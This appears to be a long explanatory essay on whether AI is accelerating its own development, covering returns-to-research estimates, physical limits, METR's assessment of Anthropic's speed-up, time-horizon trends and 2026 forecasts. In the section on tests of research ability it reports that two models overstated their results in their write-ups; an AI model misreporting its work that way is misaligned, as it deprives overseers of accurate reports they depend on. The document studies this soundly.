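Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task a system can finish half the time. If every halving took ten times as much computing power, that length would grow only as the 0.3 power of computing power, which is slow by the standards of the semiconductor industry. But only two halvings would still turn a system that nearly always fails at 100-step tasks into one that usually succeeds. Someone who needs 80 percent reliability has to wait longer for tasks of a given length, but the length they can use also doubles with each halving. The table is only a rough approximation,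 because real systems can detect and correct some of their mistakes.

An AI model that usually ruins an experiment before finishing it adds little to AI research. Once it can usually finish, a company can run thousands of copies, and the supply of research labour jumps even though the error rate has fallen smoothly.

### Newer estimates

Davidson and Thomas Houlden later simulated progress in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, assuming that AI labour grows while computing power for experiments stays constant. Their central estimate of the returns parameter was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill obtained higher central estimates of 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. But they think the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people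 realise, and they would prefer experiments to more estimates of the same kind.

The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates AI's capability from its efficiency, which the other estimates combine. Tadepalli objects that in the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could replace a star researcher. Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks that all have to get done. AI progress must both let AI take on more of these tasks and reduce the computing power it needs for the tasks it already does. If AI never learns some tasks, the people doing them become the bottleneck. If it learns every task but becomes no more efficient, the same chips are spread over more work.

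Each requirement has its own returns parameter, and an explosion needs both to be above one. By Tadepalli's pooled estimate, efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has been growing about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives returns of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. For the share of tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which doubled every 131 days from 2023. Based on the spread of human completion times in METR's test, each doubling should let AI do about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. After subtracting the part of this progress due to more powerful chips, the returns are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

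In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, both figures were above one in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. But the calculation assumes that METR's tasks represent AI research. It also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so the 49 percent doesn't account for the bottleneck that made Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

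*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how much AI already helps the people who build it. If software efficiency and research effort grow equally fast, as the paper's rough figures suggest, the software loop sustains itself once each extra point on the capabilities index raises research productivity by about 15 percent. The paper's best guess for recent models was 9 percent, which is below the threshold even though it takes at face value a productivity survey that probably exaggerates the gain. But the figure has been rising, and a loop can become self-sustaining because AI does more of the research, without any change in how hard ideas are to find.

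All these estimates treat software in isolation, but the rest of the economy could supply some of what software lacks to keep accelerating. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields of research that help each other and an economy that spends some of its extra output on research. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough. These results are a good reason not to be reassured by a software returns parameter of 0.9.

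### How much room is left

Forethought's essay on the three loops estimates how far each could go before reaching physical limits. It measures this in effective computing power, so a tenfold gain in efficiency counts the same as ten times as many chips. For software, it estimates about 12 orders of magnitude, though its summary gives 13.

Five of the twelve orders of magnitude would come from matching the efficiency of human learning. Forethought supposes that the first AI to match the best human experts will take 10^29 operations to train, and that a person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24. The other seven are an estimate of how much more efficient than the brain software could become, and the essay describes the uncertainty in that estimate as very wide.

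Both parts could be far off. Cannell estimated that training a human-level AI would take up to 10^26 operations, which would reduce the first part from five orders of magnitude to three, while Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 would raise it to nearly seven. The second part isn't based on any measurement. Eth and Davidson argue that humans are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, only the first on Earth able to do science. That is a good reason to think the brain can be improved on, but the room for improvement could be one order of magnitude or seven. If Cannell is right that the brain is close to the best possible design, the whole distance might be about three orders of magnitude, or ten doublings, instead of forty.

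The other two loops have clearer limits. Chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude with present methods, and by six in total before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computation needs to erase information. Chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by nine more if machines in space captured the Sun's entire output.

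If the recent relation between computing power and ability continues, Forethought equates the room for improvement in software, a trillionfold gain in effective computing power, with about four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That is only a few steps on a logarithmic scale of ability, but a single step of that size has already changed what people use AI for.

### When returns start high and then fall

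At a physical limit the returns parameter must be zero, since more research can't achieve anything further. If a software loop starts with a parameter above one, its acceleration therefore has to end when the parameter falls to one. That fall could begin early. If researchers have already made half the possible gain in how well their programs use the chips, for example, AI can at most double that gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that progress will come in spurts for this reason, as AI exhausts the parts of the work it is good at and has to wait for the others.

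The table shows how many doublings occur within a year if the returns parameter falls linearly to zero at the limit and the first doubling again takes a month.

| Returns parameter at the start | Limit 40 doublings away | Limit 10 doublings away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 15 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 26 | 9 |

When the limit is distant, starting with returns above one makes an enormous difference. Fifteen doublings improve software about 33,000-fold, and five only 32-fold. When the limit is close, all three loops finish the year behind one that doubled every month, which would complete 12 doublings. So even a precise estimate of today's returns is not enough for a forecast without some idea of the distance to the limit.

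The acceleration also ends much earlier than the growth. In the middle row, where the limit is 40 doublings away, the fastest doubling takes about 19 days and comes after software has improved about a hundredfold. More than 30 doublings remain at that point, but each soon takes longer than the one before. Starting at 1.5 brings the fastest doubling down to five days, which is possible only if training and testing no longer take months. Forethought puts the theoretical minimum at about a day per doubling, roughly a hundred times the recent pace. For software, its reason is that companies can make and test some improvements to a trained model within a day.

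Most of the danger in these scenarios comes from assuming that the first doubling takes one month. If it took six months instead, the loop that starts at 1.2 with a distant limit would complete only two doublings in its first year. The size of the initial speed-up depends on how many copies a company can run, how well they work together and how many experiments they can run. Whitfill and Wu's estimates and Trammell's model bear on these factors. A loop with returns below one can also be dangerous if it starts fast enough.

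A slowdown in software may not be permanent either. In what Forethought calls the bumpy scenario, software improves by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, while the two chip loops are still held back by the time it takes to build factories. The chip loops start slowly and accelerate later. AI far beyond human ability would then arrive only after a long industrial expansion, and the countries that can build fastest would have as much influence over it as the companies with the best algorithms.

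## Whether AI progress has sped up

AI companies already use their own models for much of their research. If that creates a strong feedback loop, progress should speed up well before AI does all the work. The most detailed check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR. It concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up now comes from AI.

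### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and looked at benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. It took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models.

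The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the inclusion of those models.

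That interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models to include, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. METR's overall estimate of "around twice" also draws on other evidence, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

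*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on METR's graph, gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which makes the old one about 15. Both trends are straight lines on the index, so taking the exponential of the score turns them into exponentials, the second with about twice the percentage growth rate of the first. The finding therefore concerns the rate that matters to foom, at least on that scale. But the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Infobae mentions METR's worry that it may exaggerate real improvement. METR also thinks Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive.

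METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

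Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Full publication might not have ended the argument, since METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

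The redactions matter because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold near this figure. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version the company put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

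### Faster staff and faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, those who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats such answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and how it framed its questions. People are also bad at judging their own speed. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that programmers were leaving out tasks they expected AI to speed up a lot, so its estimate of the speedup was probably a lower bound.

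The amount of code gives a rough check. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. METR (2026) estimated the effect on research output, generously assuming that each line is as useful as before. In one of its models, coding took half of a researcher's time, and output depends equally on code and on everything else, growing as the square root of each. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. METR's other models also gave multipliers above two.

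When researchers get 2.8 or even 12 times as much done, the company's models do not improve that much faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards in three steps from the doubled rate to the productivity it would require. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Capability comes from better software and more training compute. If software supplied half of past progress and growth in training compute has not sped up, the rate of software progress must triple for the overall rate to double. If software supplied two thirds, the rate of software progress must be 2.5 times what it was. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

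Software progress in turn depends on researchers and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a gain in software of 2 to 3 times requires researchers to do 4 to 9 times as much work, the square of the gain.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore puts the productivity gain needed by now at about 10, and it would have to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate. Her figure is close to the 12 in the polls, but she calls it very uncertain, and the agreement may be luck. It depends mostly on the square in the second step. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips were as low as the lower of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, no amount of extra labour could double progress without more computing power.

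### Whether Anthropic was catching up

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, suggests a simpler explanation for the change at Anthropic, which is that it may come from the same improvement OpenAI made a year earlier. In 2024, OpenAI began to use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. The slope of OpenAI's scores roughly doubled and then stayed steady, and Anthropic's slope did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's change to AI help, because the AI agents of 2024 were not good enough.

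The industry-wide data partly support this. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Part of nostalgebraist's account is compatible with METR's, since METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. They disagree about why progress is still fast a year later. A comparison with OpenAI would help show whether the cause is AI help or reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers also have strong AI tools, so its progress should have sped up again in 2026 if AI help is the cause, but not if the cause is reinforcement learning, because OpenAI has already had its jump from that.

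dprkay drew other lines through METR's data and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits quite well. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Anthropic's previous best, Opus, so part of the year's gain may have come from a change in size that happens only once. A jump alone fits badly, because the unreleased models kept improving quickly afterwards.

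An industry's total revenue can grow at an accelerating rate even when each company's growth rate is constant. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found this pattern in the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, so it grows 3.6-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 6.7-fold, but its growth can never exceed tenfold a year. A graph of the best model from any company can also show a misleading acceleration when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

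### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure covers many companies and goes back further. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took them from a few seconds to many hours. They then ran AI systems on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each system's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. A system's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 percent. It represents the amount of human work the AI can replace half the time. METR (2026) warns that it is not how long an AI can work alone, since the AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

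Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models had, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Someone who needed reliability would therefore have seen hardly any progress. In the earlier example of a task that a single mistake ruins, the 50 percent horizon is always about three times the 80 percent one. For Opus 4.5 it was nearly eleven times as long, so that example does not describe how Opus 4.5 fails.

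By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and Understanding AI reports that the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Time horizons vary even more with the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates a horizon of between a month and several years for easy-to-check software tasks as of March 2026.

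Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's revised test, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, a doubling about every three and a half months. The essay predicts that growth will slow down again, because companies were rapidly increasing their spending on computing power for reinforcement learning, which was a small part of their total spending. If that part starts at 1 percent of the total, its share can grow tenfold only twice before it reaches 100 percent.

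Epoch AI fitted different curves to four measures of AI progress, including its own index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Three of the four showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023. Two straight lines fitted those three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. On this fit, the time horizon itself switched from one exponential to a faster one. But several continuously accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well.

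The next table shows why we cannot tell from the data which of the rival curves is right. Each curve starts from the horizon of Opus 4.5. The third row uses the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli took from METR's data since 2023, and the second and fourth rows start at that pace.

| Kind of growth | Horizon after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 16 hours | 52 hours |
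| Sigmoid, with a ceiling of 100 hours | 26 hours | 71 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 131 days | 33 hours | 230 hours |
| Super-exponential, each doubling 10% shorter | 42 hours | 1,040 hours |

An error range like the one for Opus 4.6 would include all four values after one year. After two years the curves are far apart, but distinguishing the last two would require a test with tasks that take people months.

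A sigmoid is hard to rule out while the horizon is far below the curve's ceiling. But a single sigmoid's percentage growth rate can only fall, and the horizon's has recently risen. Explaining that rise requires a second sigmoid, which reasoning models started before the first had flattened. A super-exponential curve fits the rise, but it could reach infinity just because the AI had become reliable, as the mean time between failures did in the earlier example.

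### Tests of research ability

Whether the speed-up continues depends partly on how much of the research AI can take over. The hardest part to automate may be research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill in AI models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so differences in coding ability did not affect the result. The models were compared with the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. The efficiency of AI models on the test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

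This bears on the argument about a fixed stock of chips. If a company's AI can learn as much from one experiment as people learn from 2.3, it can learn 2.3 times as much with the same chips. Four doublings a year would multiply that by 16, which is much faster than the supply of chips is growing. But the trend covers less than a year, or three to four doublings, and in all eight tasks the models worked on a problem that somebody else had chosen.

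Models do much worse when they have to come up with the method themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that would match a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

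*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions that human researchers had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original projects' researchers rejected both results.

These cover only one invention and two research questions, so they are closer to case studies than to measurements. They fit what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI mostly helps people and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. An AI that chooses experiments well and codes quickly can speed up a human researcher a great deal even if it rarely has a good new idea. In that case, finding good ideas does not get faster while the other work does, so by Amdahl's law it will take up a growing share of research time.

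### The growth of computing power

AI companies would make progress even without feedback, because they keep buying more chips. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Chip sales, measured in computing power, were therefore growing more slowly when Anthropic's progress sped up, which fits METR's finding that training compute was not the cause. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI counts chips sold worldwide and Anthropic's share could have risen.

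The number of AI agents that companies can run has grown faster than that. Epoch AI estimated in November that this number rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit the work better. That growth could speed up research even if the models had stopped improving. Under power-law returns, the steady growth rate of capability is proportional to the growth rate of effort. If AI agents, growing 4.6-fold a year, replaced the companies' staff, growing about 2.4-fold, as the main source of effort, progress would become log 4.6 / log 2.4, or about 1.7, times as fast and remain at that faster rate.

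That is near METR's figure, although AI agents do not yet supply most of the effort that counts. It is also a step to a faster exponential rather than a continuing acceleration. METR's attribution to AI would be correct in this case, but chip makers would deserve most of the credit. A feedback loop would still exist if revenue from better models paid for the chips, as Todd suggests, but its speed would depend on how fast factories can make chips. Epoch AI expects the growth in agent capacity to slow.

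### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters have reacted strongly to METR's result. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress a great deal. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

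Their main reason is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Cotra similarly reasons that if better AI makes researchers faster, and faster researchers make better AI, extrapolating the recent acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, though she calls that extrapolation naive. Before METR's assessment, Jack Clark of Anthropic had forecast a somewhat longer timeline from public information alone, giving a more than 60 percent chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 455*).

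In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi argues that people who changed their minds because of METR's report had been too sceptical before. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi is right on that point, since a forecaster who expected 1.2 and sees evidence for 1.9 should raise the estimate.

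How far to move is less clear. nostalgebraist's argument applies to any forecast that rests on the change at Anthropic, because a company that was late to a new method would show the same bend. Even if AI did cause the change, the extrapolation holds only if the gains from each generation of AI outpace the growing difficulty of the research, and estimates of the returns parameter still range from below one to above one. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and is not confident of the result. For now, these forecasts are best treated as well-informed opinions, and a year of data will be a strong test of them.

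### Applying rwallace's test

rwallace's rule fails if some process that helps to improve itself shows sustained faster-than-exponential improvement. AI research is a much better test of it than Eurisko or chip design was, because AI now does a noticeable part of the work. The percentage growth rate at Anthropic, on the exponential of the index, has roughly doubled once. Over a period that includes the change, that is faster than exponential growth. But a single step to a faster exponential would give the same result, and rwallace's prediction says "sustained".

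The speed-up might not last. Suppose AI doubled research productivity once, in October 2025, and effort otherwise keeps doubling every year, with power-law returns. Progress at first runs at twice the old rate, but cumulative effort soon goes back to doubling about every year. Progress therefore averages 1.6 times the old rate in the first year, 1.2 times in the second and 1.1 times in the third. The first-year figure falls within METR's confidence interval, so the data so far are consistent with a gain that is already fading.

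If we take the old trend as 15 points a year and the new one as 29, the possibilities lead to different scores after October 2026.

| What happens to the rate of progress | Points gained in 6 months | Points gained in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| It fades, after a one-off doubling of productivity | 10 | 19 |
| It stays at twice the old rate | 14.5 | 29 |
| It doubles again over the year | 17 | 42 |

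After six months, the scores predicted by a steady rate of progress and a rising one differ by less than three points. Two versions of the same Anthropic model can differ by more than half that much, if dprkay has identified them correctly in METR's graph. After a year the gap is 13 points, which should be visible if scores aren't already too close to the maximum. That condition may be hard to meet, because METR says that scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are nearing the maximum. If new, harder tasks are added, older models would have to be tested on them too, so that a change in the rate of progress could be distinguished from a change in the test.

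Even a second doubling of the growth rate would leave room for doubt, since a new training method could produce another step, as reasoning models did. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study of expert forecasts, uses a demanding definition of acceleration, a tripled rate of progress held for two years. That would rule out a brief surge, but growth whose rate tripled and then stayed constant would meet the definition and still be exponential. To contradict rwallace, the growth rate has to rise for several periods in a row.

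Other measurements could give an answer sooner. If feedback is responsible, each generation of models should raise research productivity by more than the last one did, and the rise should continue even when the number of chips and staff stays the same. The time between useful generations should also shrink. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, but that shows a short generation time only if each helped build the next. Anthropic has figures on algorithmic progress that would help answer this, and it showed many of them to METR, but they are among the parts it redacted.
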